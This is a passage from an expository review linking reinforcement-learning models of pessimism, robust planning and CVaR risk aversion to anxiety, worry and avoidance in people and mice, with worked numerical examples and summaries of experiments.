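Mild pessimism fades within a step or two, but strong pessimism barely fades. This difference matters when there is something to gain. If a coin worth 1 is placed on the step from the third position to the second, an agent with w = 0.9 values that step at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and takes the coin. An agent with w = 0.5 values it at 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and leaves by the exit, although it could have taken the coin and left safely one step later.

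In the simulations, the agent's pessimism is always a false belief. The agent picks the action it values most at each step, but it computes those values assuming that it will not do so at later steps.

### What the simulations reproduce

The first simulation used a small grid with one square worth 10, another worth −10, and γ = 0.95. With w = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those right beside it. With w = 0.5, negative values spread into the surrounding squares. With w = 0, they spread further and the agent took a route that stayed farther from the harmful square. Zorowitz and colleagues compare this to fear generalisation, in which people come to fear places, events and thoughts increasingly remote from the original threat.

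They then simulated the balloon task, a common laboratory test of risk-taking. A participant earns money with each pump of a virtual balloon, but each pump also raises the chance that the balloon pops and the participant loses the money. The participant can cash out at any time. In two studies that they cite, more anxious people cashed out earlier. Their simulated agents likewise stopped sooner at w = 0.6 than at w = 1, and sooner still at w = 0.2.

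A simplified version of the balloon task shows why. Suppose that each of the first four pumps safely earns 1 and that the fifth always bursts the balloon and loses all 4. An ordinary planner pumps four times and cashes out. An agent with w = 0.6 expects that it might pump again after earning 4, so it values that position at 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6. The fourth pump is then worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the agent stops after three. An agent with w = 0.2 stops after two. Neither gains any safety by stopping early. Doubling the weight on losses would not change the ordinary planner's choice, since it already expects to cash out before the fifth pump. In the real task, though, any pump might burst the balloon, so stronger loss aversion, risk aversion or an exaggerated estimate of the danger would also lead people to cash out early.

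The model fits less well in a task where people collect tokens near a sleeping predator and lose them all if it wakes. Anxious participants' hesitation depended more on how much they stood to lose. To reproduce this, Zorowitz and colleagues had to assume as well that people are slower to take actions they value less. But Bach, who ran the experiment, reported in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* (2015) that trait anxiety did not affect overall approach times. This is hard to reconcile with the model, because a lower w makes continuing less valuable in general, which under the added assumption should make anxious people slower overall.

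#### Plans that begin with a loss

People often reject a plan that starts with a large loss even when a larger gain follows. Quentin Huys and colleagues called this aversive pruning in 2012. On their account, a planner can't examine every branch of a decision tree and stops searching a branch when it reaches a large loss, so it misses the later gain. The tendency was stronger in people with more depressive symptoms in one study and in people with more anxiety symptoms in another.

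Pessimism produces the same choices without any pruning. Suppose plan A starts with a loss of 70, followed by a choice between gaining 100 and losing 20. Plan B starts with a loss of 20, followed by a choice between gaining 20 and losing 20. If the agent chooses well later, A yields 30 and B yields 0. With w = 0.5, A is worth −70 + 50 − 10 = −30 and B is worth −20 + 10 − 10 = −20. The agent picks B because, although it has considered the gain of 100, it doubts that it will choose it.

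Zorowitz and colleagues suggest an experiment to distinguish pruning from pessimism. If the later gain in plan A rises from 100 to 200, someone who has pruned that branch will not notice the change, but a pessimist will now value A at 20 and switch to it.

#### From anxiety to depression

Almost half of people who have ever been diagnosed with depression have also been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder, and some researchers think that the anxiety often comes first. They reason that people who avoid things miss out on rewards and eventually conclude that no rewards are available. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated this in another grid by stopping the computation of values after three and after five rounds. With w = 0.6, negative values gradually spread until the agent expected no reward and stopped acting.

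This shows that one false belief could produce both conditions, but it isn't evidence that the belief does so in patients. The more pessimistic agent in the first grid kept moving, so giving up depends on the layout as well as on w.

The model may also explain why anxiety can return after treatment. Suppose therapy brings a person's w from 0.5 back to 1. A model-based planner can recompute every value at once, but a model-free learner has to revisit, often repeatedly, the situations it has learned to avoid.

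### Slow predators and fast ones

Zorowitz and colleagues derived a more distinctive prediction. If anxious people doubt their later choices, anxiety should affect behavior only when there is time for later choices. They cite a 2019 experiment by Bowen Fung and colleagues in which 28 people lay in a brain scanner and watched a virtual predator approach. Participants earned two cents for each second they stayed and could flee at any time until the predator attacked. If they hadn't fled by then, they got a mild electric shock and lost what they had earned on that trial.

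All the predators approached at the same speed, but "fast" ones tended to attack early, from far away, and "slow" ones late. People with higher trait anxiety fled earlier from slow predators, with each extra point on the anxiety questionnaire raising the chance of fleeing by about 5 per cent. Anxiety had no detectable effect on when people fled from fast predators.

This is the pattern that the model predicts, but several other explanations fit it too:

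- **Different brain systems.** Fung and colleagues argued that anxiety affects the slower, deliberative brain circuits that deal with distant threats and leaves the reflexive ones alone. This needs no belief about one's own later choices. In the scanner, more anxious people showed more activity in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex when facing slow predators than when facing fast ones.
- **Distance or delay.** Slow predators came closer and also allowed more time. In PsyPost's *Anxious people are more successful in escaping from virtual predators, study finds*, Fung acknowledged that the experiment could not tell which of the two mattered.
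- **Different expectations of attack.** Bach suggested that anxious people in the token task started with different assumptions about how likely an attack was. The same could be true here, since participants had to learn when each predator tended to attack.

The fast predators also make a weaker comparison than Zorowitz and colleagues imply. The researchers describe these predators as attacking immediately, which would leave no later steps to consider. But based on the approach speed and average attack distances, a fast predator typically took about seven seconds to attack and a slow one about thirteen. People facing a fast predator could therefore still put off fleeing, so the model should predict a smaller effect of anxiety than with slow predators, rather than no effect. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

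It is also unclear whether the anxious participants overavoided. They earned less money overall but escaped slow predators more often, so the answer depends on how much money it is worth giving up to avoid a shock.

A better test would measure trust in one's own choices directly. People usually prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that doesn't, even when the average reward is the same. One explanation is that they expect to choose well. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated a task in which every final option gave a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Agents with w = 1 preferred the option with a further choice, and this preference weakened as w fell. The model predicts that anxious people should value extra choices less, or even prefer to have none. A general dislike of losses or risk would not obviously produce this effect, since the rewards are the same either way.

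Even this would test only one version of the theory. A person who trusts their own decisions but thinks the world responds unpredictably will also expect avoidance to fail, and so may someone who isn't sure what situation they are in. These beliefs lead to similar avoidance but may need different therapies. Zorowitz and colleagues think the model best suits generalised and social anxiety, because both involve thinking about the future. It does not explain the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder or the memory disturbances of post-traumatic stress.

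### Worst-case learning and robust planning

Engineers had built pessimism into agents well before psychiatrists used it to explain anxiety. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a worst-case version of Q-learning that minimises the largest total cost the agent could incur. *SQT* (2024) gives the update in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, it is

Q(s, a) ← min [Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

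The agent starts with high values and only lowers them, so each value records the worst result its action has produced. Once the trap in the earlier passage has sprung, the value of entering stays at −5.5 however many harmless trips follow. The agent would refuse to enter even if the trap sprang only once in a million trips, or if somebody had since removed it. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Conditional value at risk is less extreme because it averages over the worst fraction of outcomes.

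García and Fernández (2015) group Heger's and Gaskett's methods together as ways of guarding against the worst outcome, but the two methods guard against different things. Heger's agent assumes it will have bad luck but will choose well afterwards, which is why its update keeps the "max". The corridor has no randomness and always offers a safe exit, so this agent has no reason to leave early and takes the coin. Gaskett's agent with w = 0 refuses the coin because it assumes it will choose badly later.

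Robust planning applies the worst case to the agent's knowledge of the world. In a robust Markov decision process, with π as the policy and P as the set of plausible models p, the value of a state is

V*(s) = max over π of [min over p in P of V(s; π, p)]

The agent becomes more cautious as the set of probabilities it considers possible grows. At the passage, entering is worth 3.5 − 9p on average, where p is the probability that the trap springs. An agent that knows only that p is between 5 and 30 per cent plans for the worst case, 30 per cent, so it values entering at 0.8 and goes in. If the range extends to 45 per cent, it values entering at −0.55 and stays out.

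Mahajan and Seymour note that designers often derive the set from the statistical uncertainty in the agent's estimates. The agent can then become less cautious as evidence arrives. After seeing seven harmless runs and no harmful ones, it can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a chance of harm above about 35 per cent. Staying out becomes better only at 39 per cent, so the agent enters. Heger's agent cannot become less cautious in this way once it has recorded a bad result.

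Choosing the set of models is difficult in more complicated worlds. Some methods include every model within a certain statistical distance of a best guess, while in *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) the designer lists a finite number of candidates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) deals with dangers that nobody can list in advance. It describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case over a set of world-models, and a single number sets how many models the agent considers. Because such an agent has little reason to explore, it can hand decisions to a mentor. Methods that learn from recorded data apply a related pessimism to actions that the data do not cover.

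### When the pessimism is sound

Some agents really do lose control of their actions, for example when a motor fails, someone pushes a robot, or an attacker takes over part of a network. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, derived the same mixture of best and worst actions for this situation. In their version, 1 − w is the actual probability that an adversary controls the agent's next action. They proved that, for any fixed probability, the learned values converge to the correct ones for a world with such an adversary. The agent needs to know the probability, but it can prepare for attacks without experiencing any.

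They tested the method in two grid worlds where each move carried a penalty of 1, and stepping off a cliff or into a puddle carried a penalty of 100 and sent the agent back to the start. They trained agents without attacks and then tested them with an adversary that took control between 0.1 and 20 per cent of the time. In the puddle world, their version of Q-learning beat the standard methods at every attack rate. When attacks were very rare, it found a route as short as the ordinary one but further from the puddles. When attacks were more frequent, it took longer detours. In the cliff world, which offered fewer alternative routes, its advantage was small. An agent that assumed a 10 per cent chance of attack still did better than the standard methods in most tests where the true chance was different, so w does not have to be exactly right.

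In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proved that planning for an adversary who sometimes takes over is a special case of robust planning. The set P consists of every world in which some other policy's action replaces the agent's own with the given probability. Doubting one's own control is here mathematically equivalent to doubting the world, which supports Zorowitz and colleagues' view that different beliefs can lead to the same avoidance. Tessler and colleagues also studied an adversary that constantly nudges the agent's actions, much as extra weight would affect a robot. In simulated robots, training against such adversaries improved performance even when nothing interfered, so some false pessimism during training can be useful.

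Later methods refine the assumed adversary. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs close to the least possible experience to learn to withstand occasional takeovers. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains agents against the most damaging interference within a fixed limit. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adjusts the strength of the interference during training.

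Most mistakes are accidental, however. Suppose an agent has four possible moves, one leading to a harm of −10 and the other three worth 0. If an adversary takes control 10 per cent of the time, the agent's position is worth −1. If the agent instead moves at random 10 per cent of the time, it hits the harm only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its position is worth −0.25. Planning for the worst action would overstate the danger of these random moves fourfold. For accidental mistakes, the method of Klima and colleagues allows a designer to replace the "min" with an average over the mistakes the agent actually makes.

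Whether the agent in the corridor should leave the coin therefore depends on how reliable it actually is. If it takes the worst action half the time, then from two steps away it has a one in four chance of reaching the harm. The expected loss is 2.5, so it should leave a coin worth 1. If it errs one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.1, and an agent that still plans with w = 0.5 is overavoiding, giving up an expected net gain of 0.9.

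A designer can often find out which case applies by testing the agent in a simulator and counting how often it takes a harmful action when a safe one is available. The test has to place the agent close to the danger, because a pessimistic agent leaves the corridor early and would otherwise make few of the late decisions the designer needs to see.

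## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

An agent that knows the true odds and trusts its own later choices can still be cautious if it gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Economists call such an agent risk-averse. The agent can apply the extra weight while it learns or when it compares plans. If it applies the weight again at every step of a long plan, mild caution can turn into a refusal to act.

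### Learning more from bad surprises

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) apply the extra weight during learning, by making the agent react more strongly to negative prediction errors than to positive ones. They proved that the resulting algorithms converge. For a single choice, this amounts to using one learning rate, η₊, for better-than-expected outcomes and a higher one, η₋, for worse-than-expected outcomes.

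A fixed payment soon stops causing surprises, so the agent learns its true value. A variable payment keeps causing surprises in both directions, and if η₋ is the larger rate, its value settles below the average. For example, the value of a picture that pays 0 or 40 cents with equal chance settles around 40 × η₊ / (η₊ + η₋), which is 20 cents if the rates are equal but about 13 cents if η₋ is twice η₊. In the second case, the agent prefers a picture that always pays 20 cents. The same arithmetic makes an agent overestimate danger when it learns more slowly from safety than from harm.

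*Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* describes a 2012 experiment in which Niv and colleagues had sixteen people learn the payoffs of five pictures and choose between them. One picture always paid 20 cents, and another paid either 0 or 40 cents. On some trials participants had to take whichever picture appeared, so even someone who disliked the risky picture kept learning about it. Mahajan and Seymour report that a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises explained the choices better than an ordinary learning model or one in which extra money has diminishing value. The more risk-averse participants had higher learning rates for bad surprises relative to good ones.

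Some evidence links this bias to anxiety. In *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 49 people who chose between decks of cards in a brain scanner. In half of the blocks, the two decks had the same average but one varied more. Participants tended to prefer the more variable deck when both were better than average. Across all the equal-average blocks, people with higher trait anxiety liked variability less, with a correlation of about −0.31. The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and people with higher combined scores for anxiety and depression learned relatively more from bad ones.

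The scans suggested that the bias might arise in two brain regions. The habenula, a tiny structure deep in the brain, responded to outcomes that were worse than expected, while the ventral tegmental area responded to better ones. In people who learned more from bad surprises, activity in the two regions moved in opposite directions more strongly after bad outcomes. This is a correlation in a small sample. In a separate online sample of 213 people, the link between anxiety and dislike of variability was only about half as strong.

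### Bigger prizes and lower scores

Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule avoids a flaw in the variance penalty, which can lower a route's score when one of its possible rewards increases. With λ = 0.1, the earlier route that gives a reward of 0 or 12 scored 2.4. If the larger reward rises to 20, the score falls to 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, even though the route is never worse than before and sometimes better. Under Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, an agent that learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones raises its value for the route from 4 to about 6.7.

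Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with the problem differently, by leaving the good outcomes out of the calculation. For a return G,

CVaR at level α = the average of G over the worst fraction α of cases

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. If the worst fraction ends partway through a group of equal outcomes, only the part of the group inside that fraction counts.

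Suppose the trap in the earlier passage springs 10 per cent of the time, so that entering is worth −5.5 in a tenth of cases and 3.5 in the rest. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases consists of that tenth and an equal share of harmless trips. The average is (−5.5 + 3.5) / 2 = −1, so the agent stays out. In effect, the agent has raised the chance of the trap springing from 10 to 50 per cent. As long as α is at least as large as the probability p of the worst outcome, CVaR multiplies that probability by 1/α:

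| α | Trap's weight in the average | Value of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 50% | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −5.5 |

CVaR is thus a form of robust planning. The agent plans for the least favourable probabilities, assuming no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it was originally.

Financial firms have long used a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction. It does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are. If a plan has a 5 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise yields 0, its value at risk at α = 0.1 is 0 whether the disaster is a loss of 10 or 1,000. Its CVaR is −5 in the first case and −500 in the second. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, favour CVaR because it reflects how bad the tail outcomes are and because it satisfies a set of mathematical requirements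 for a consistent measure of risk, which value at risk and variance do not.

However, the worst outcomes are not always harmful. At α = 0.5, the route that pays 0 or 12 is worth 0, and it would still be worth 0 if the larger prize were 1,200. An agent with this objective would take a sure payment of 5 instead. A designer who cares about injuries rather than missed prizes can apply CVaR to a separate count of harm and evaluate rewards by their average.

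### An agent that abandons its own plan

In a plan with several steps, the agent has to decide which future its "worst fraction" refers to. Gagne and Dayan compare three answers:

- **Fixed CVaR.** At every step, the agent looks at the whole distribution of returns from that point on and applies the same α.
- **Precommitted CVaR.** The agent applies α once, to the distribution seen from the start, and adjusts α along the way so that its later choices serve that original objective.
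- **Nested CVaR.** The agent works backwards from the end. It applies α to the last step, uses the result as the value of arriving there, applies α again to the step before, and so on.

With R for the reward at each step, the nested value is

CVaR[R₀ + γ CVaR[R₁ + γ CVaR[R₂ + …]]]

The fixed form can make an agent contradict itself, although it seems the most natural. In Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent with α = 0.1 first chooses left or right. Left gives a reward of −4 for certain. Right gives a reward of 2 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with 90 per cent probability and −2 otherwise.

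At the start, the worst tenth of cases after going right are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second choice. These cases average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it plans to gamble there and 0 if it plans to play safe, so it goes right, intending to gamble if it reaches the second choice. But when it gets there, it applies α = 0.1 to the outcomes still ahead. The worst tenth of the gamble is a loss of 2, so the agent takes the safe option instead.

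Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. The agent changes its mind even though it knew it might end up at the second choice. As a result, the CVaR it was trying to maximise at the start falls from 0.7 to 0.

A precommitted agent avoids the contradiction by raising α from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches the second choice. Every outcome still possible at that point is already in the original worst tenth, so the agent should now maximise the plain average, which leads it to gamble. A nested agent stays consistent by predicting from the start that it will play safe at the second choice, and it values the move to the right on that basis.

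The nested agent can be far more cautious than you would expect from its α. Gagne and Dayan extended the example so that either option at the second choice could also lead, through three successive 10 per cent chances, to a loss of 5. Seen from the start, the chance of that loss after going right is one in 10,000. But the nested agent considers the worst tenth of outcomes at each stage, so it treats the loss as certain. It therefore goes left and accepts a certain loss of 4, although going right and then playing safe would earn it about 1.8 on average.

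Oddly, a precommitted agent becomes bolder after bad luck and more cautious after good luck, because the bad luck it has already had counts towards the worst cases it planned for. Gagne and Dayan show this in a grid where reaching the goal on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom into lava gives −15. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the row just above the lava, where it would have turned back if it had started there. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back once it slips. The nested agent quits at the start.

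Which of these agents overavoids depends on the goal. If a designer wants the worst fifth or so of whole missions to go as well as possible, the precommitted agent is right to continue along the edge of the lava. If someone else will bear the consequences from that point on, or the mission has changed, the original commitment may no longer be worth keeping.

### How caution compounds

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an exact formula for the effect of nesting under a simple kind of danger. Suppose a reward of 1 lies some steps away and each step has a fixed chance h of ending the journey with nothing. For each step, an ordinary agent multiplies the reward by the chance of surviving it, 1 − h, which is the same as discounting by γ = 1 − h.

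Now suppose the agent applies CVaR at each step. Let V be the value of surviving the next one. The worst fraction α of cases contains all the failures, which make up h and are worth 0, and a share α − h of survivals, which are worth V. Their average is

(α − h) V / α = (1 − h/α) V

Each step therefore multiplies the value by 1 − h/α instead of 1 − h. Since h = 1 − γ, the agent behaves as if its discount factor were

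γ′ = 1 − (1 − γ)/α

The formula holds when α is larger than h. Otherwise, the worst fraction contains only failures, and even a reward one step away is worth 0.

With a 5 per cent hazard, the values are:

| α | γ′ | Value of a reward of 1, ten steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

An agent with α = 0.2 would rather take 0.1 immediately than set out for the reward. This choice lowers its average return by about 0.5 each time. The agent might look impatient to an observer, because a low α has the same effect here as heavy discounting.

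Nesting is the more lenient method in this problem, so it is not always the most cautious. Over ten steps the agent fails about 40 per cent of the time, so the worst fifth of all journeys ends with nothing. An agent that applies α = 0.2 once, to the whole journey, therefore values the reward at 0, whereas the nested agent values it at 0.06. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, also found nesting more lenient in the balloon task, where one burst ends everything.

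Nesting makes an agent most excessively cautious when later good luck could make up for earlier bad luck. Gagne and Dayan consider a series of stages, in each of which the agent gains 1 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise loses 1. At α = 0.15, a single stage has a CVaR of about −0.33. A nested agent adds these values up, so it values ten stages at −3.3 and would give up some reward to avoid them. Yet the average total over ten stages is 8, and even the worst 15 per cent of series average about 4.9, because a run of ten rarely contains more than two or three losses.

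Gagne and Dayan suggest that some extreme caution could come from treating one long undertaking as a series of separate risks and judging each at its worst. If so, they predict, encouraging people to consider the undertaking as a whole should make them less averse to it. But for a journey that a single accident can end, the arithmetic suggests that considering the whole would make people more averse, so an experiment would need both kinds of task.

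### Risk aversion in people's choices

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan tested CVaR on existing data from the two-step task, in which a first choice leads by chance to one of two second choices. They used data from the 792 participants, out of more than 2,000, who responded on all 200 trials. In their model, people estimate each option's chance of winning and track how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty shrinks when a person tries the option and grows when they don't. A person with a low α judges an option by the lower end of the plausible range for its chance of winning, and so avoids options they have not tried recently.

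The CVaR model fitted better than the ordinary one in 40.2 per cent of participants, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The average improvement was small, at 2.7 points on the Bayesian information criterion, on which the ordinary model scored about 370. But the improvement was substantial for many of the participants whom the CVaR model fitted better, and many of them had an α below 0.2. The result therefore supports strong risk aversion in a sizeable minority rather than in people generally.

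The reanalysis also casts some doubt on the learning rates that other studies report. In the risk-averse participants, adding CVaR raised the estimated learning rate and lowered the estimated tendency to repeat choices out of habit. Gagne and Dayan illustrated the problem by simulating agents that chose option A for several trials before it stopped giving rewards. An agent with α = 1 switched to option B on trial 10, but one with α = 0.1 did not switch until trial 13 because it had less information about B. A researcher who leaves risk out of the model would conclude that the second agent learns slowly or repeats choices out of habit.

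The α in this model combines dislike of a known gamble with dislike of not knowing the odds. The task also cannot distinguish the three forms of CVaR, because all three led to equivalent results. Yamamori and Robinson suggest that the task may also be too simple to show how anxiety affects planning. Gagne and Dayan did not compare anxious people with others.

There seem to be no tests of CVaR in people with anxiety disorders. The closest study is probably *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits* (Lin and Dolan, 2024), in which two online samples of 79 and 91 people from the general population did an earlier version of the card task. In the study's model, people learn the full range of cards in each deck and then base their choice on the lower or upper part of it. This model fitted both samples better than models with one or two learning rates. People who relied more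 on the lower part tended to score higher on rumination, the habit of dwelling on distress, which is common in both anxiety and depression. The correlations were only about 0.22 and 0.24 in size, and the first just missed statistical significance.

The two card studies point to different mechanisms. In the online samples the bias seemed to lie in how people used what they had learned, while in the later scanner study a bias in learning itself explained the choices best. Another possibility is that anxious people are avoiding regret. According to *A causal role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in regulating anticipated regret* (2026), people with high trait anxiety relied more on minimising regret than on maximising the expected reward. Avoiding regret differs from focusing on the worst outcomes, since a person can also regret missing a large prize, which CVaR would not capture. None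 of these experiments involved long sequences of risky choices, where the theory makes its most distinctive predictions.

### Worry as planning for the worst

Risk aversion could also shape what people think about when they have no decision to make. A planner can use spare time to imagine possible events and work out how to respond. In *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, Gagne and Dayan (2022) connect this offline planning with worry and rumination. According to Mahajan and Seymour, Gagne and Dayan combined CVaR with prioritised replay, a method in which an agent goes over remembered or simulated events, ordered by how much replaying each one would improve its choices.

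The trap example shows why such an agent would dwell on disasters. Suppose the agent can work on one of two ideas. The first would improve the outcome by 3 when the trap springs, perhaps by limiting the injury, and the second would improve it by 3 when the trap stays shut. The trap springs 10 per cent of the time, so the first idea raises the average return by 0.3 and the second raises it by 2.7. An ordinary planner therefore works on the second. But for a planner with α = 0.1, the first idea raises the objective by 3 and the second doesn't raise it at all, because the objective includes only the cases in which the trap springs.

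This explains what people worry about better than why they keep worrying. A planner that has found the best protection gains nothing more by going over the same disaster. In *What if your worry problem is really a planning problem?*, Sharp proposes that people with chronic worry also misjudge when to start and stop planning. They may underestimate how much time and effort planning takes, and so lie in bed preparing for a job interview that is months away. Or they may refuse to stop until they have a plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success, and keep searching even if no such plan exists. Sharp also thinks that worriers may plan with the wrong details, such as how to breathe during the interview.

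Some experimental evidence fits the idea that worriers plan around threats that cannot affect them. In a study that Yamamori and Robinson review, healthy participants learned how likely each of two actions was to produce a reward token and a punishment token. On each trial, the researchers told them which token would count. Even when only the reward token counted, participants had difficulty ignoring the punishment token, especially if they worried more. CVaR may not explain this result, because a punishment that cannot occur should not appear anywhere in the distribution, including the worst part.

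### Brave and timid mice

Risk-averse planning can also prevent an animal from learning that something is safe. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of 26 mice that found a new object in a familiar arena. At first, all of them approached it cautiously, nose first with the tail behind. Twelve "brave" mice soon began to approach confidently, with the tail exposed, and visited often before losing interest. Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept visiting at a steady rate. Nine timid mice never approached confidently.

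In the model, each mouse believes that a predator may be watching and that the danger rises the longer it stays at the object. Every visit without an attack lowers its estimate of the danger. Curiosity draws the mouse to the object, falls while it is there and slowly recovers at the nest. A confident approach satisfies curiosity faster but makes it harder to escape from an attack. The mouse plans ahead with nested CVaR, so a low α lowers the value it assigns to long or confident visits.

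In the fitted model, the brave mice started with a fairly low and easily changed estimate of the danger. Their short visits went well, so they stayed longer, and after ten visits the estimated danger had dropped close to zero. The timid mice started with a higher and more rigid estimate for long visits. They made only short visits, which taught them little about long ones, and their curiosity faded before their estimate could fall. The model predicts that even the timid mice would eventually become confident, but this might take a very long time.

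Although the model includes CVaR, the data do not show that the mice differed in risk aversion. A mouse that expects a predator and weighs outcomes normally can behave just like one that thinks a predator is unlikely but gives that possibility extra weight. Shen and Dayan found that they could explain all the behaviour equally well with α fixed at 1 and only the initial beliefs varying. Differences in α alone could not reproduce the range of visit lengths.

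Nine mice that already knew the object met it in a familiar arena where they had never seen it. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. The fitted model gave them lower estimates of danger and a higher α than brave mice facing a new object. If α were a fixed trait of each animal, familiarity should not change it, so part of what the model attributes to risk aversion may instead reflect beliefs about danger.

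The timid mice avoided a harmless object that held no reward, so they lost little except the chance to learn this. The same behaviour would be overavoidance in a place where new objects often contain food and rarely hide predators.

### Agents that learn the whole distribution

An ordinary Q-learning agent stores only an average return for each action, which is not enough to calculate CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning gives the agent an estimate of the whole distribution of returns. One common method stores a set of quantiles, such as the returns that the agent falls short of 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent of the time.

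The agent can learn each quantile by adjusting its estimate by different amounts after good and bad surprises, similar to Mihatsch and Neuneier's method. For the quantile at level u, it raises the estimate by η × u when a return is higher and lowers it by η × (1 − u) when a return is lower. The estimate settles where a fraction u of returns fall below it. At u = 0.05, each step down is nineteen times as large as each step up, so the estimate settles where only 5% of returns are lower. In a task with many steps, the agent replaces the final return with the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate from the next state, as in Q-learning.

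With ten such quantiles, CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the lowest two. For the passage where the trap springs 10 per cent of the time, the lowest quantile is −5.5 and the other nine are 3.5, so CVaR is −1, as before. The designer can change α later without retraining the estimates, but the estimates still describe the policy the agent followed while learning them.

Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence that dopamine neurons and parts of the prefrontal cortex represent distributions of reward in a similar way, which makes it more plausible that animals could calculate something like CVaR. This calculation is still more demanding than storing one average.

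An agent that ranks actions by their lowest quantiles at every step is using fixed CVaR. Gagne and Dayan took the fixed form from this branch of engineering, so such agents can abandon their plans just as the agent in Gagne and Dayan's example does. To precommit, an agent must also track its current α and make its choices depend on it. Nested forms fit more easily into step-by-step learning. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Kose and Ruszczynski, 2020) adapts the standard value-learning methods to risk measures that apply at each step, proves that the adapted methods converge, and tests them on a complex transport problem.

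Caution of this kind tends to slow learning. In the simulations by Sui and colleagues, agents generally approached the best policy for their level of risk aversion as they gained experience, but the more risk-averse ones did so less well. One reason is that most experience provides little information about the worst outcomes. At α = 0.01, an agent needs about 10,000 trips to collect 100 from the worst 1 per cent.

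With fewer trips, the estimate can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose the trap springs on 1 per cent of trips and the agent's α is 0.01. The true CVaR of entering is −5.5, so the agent should stay out. But about 37 per cent of agents that make 100 trips will never see the trap spring, so they will estimate the CVaR at 3.5 and keep entering.

If the trap springs only once in 1,000 trips, the true CVaR is 2.6, and the agent should enter. About 90 per cent of agents will see no accident in 100 trips and will correctly keep entering. The rest will see at least one, estimate the danger at 1 per cent or more, and stay out. They then collect no further evidence, so their mistake lasts, whereas an agent that wrongly keeps entering will eventually set off the trap.

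A simulator can reduce both errors if the designer knows what the rare dangers are. The designer can make the trap spring in, for example, one trip in ten, so that the agent sees many accidents, and then weight each trip to restore the true frequency. If the designer guesses that frequency wrong, the CVaR will be wrong too, and a small α magnifies the mistake. At α = 0.01, guessing 0.5 per cent when the true frequency is 0.1 per cent changes the value of entering from 2.6 to −1, and the agent stays out of a passage it should use.

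## A separate fear system that biases action

If an agent adds rewards and punishments into one value, a large enough reward can cancel any harm. For instance, the value of entering the passage rose after the first trip even though the agent had scraped itself, so that value alone doesn't show that the passage hurts.

This works well for money but less well for bodily damage, which can build up until an animal dies or a robot breaks, when later gains can no longer help. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, argue that animals may therefore benefit from a second memory that holds only punishments. Rewards can outweigh the remembered punishment in a particular choice, but they cannot reduce it.

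### Fear as a teaching signal and fear as a push

A memory of punishment could produce avoidance in two ways. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes the puzzle that led to the older idea. A dog that hears a warning signal before each shock soon learns to jump a barrier in time to prevent the shock. After a successful jump nothing happens, and early learning theorists could not see how that could reward the dog. In Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, the dog first learns to fear the signal by Pavlovian conditioning. It then learns to jump because getting away from the signal reduces its fear, which acts as a reward.

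*Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defence, connects this theory with the actor–critic, a type of RL agent. The critic learns how good or bad each state is, and the actor learns which actions to take from the critic's prediction errors. Suppose the critic assigns a value of −8 to hearing the signal and 0 to the silence beyond the barrier. A dog that jumps gets a prediction error of 0 − (−8) = +8, so the actor becomes more likely to jump next time. Fear here is a teaching signal that influences later actions only by changing what the dog learns.

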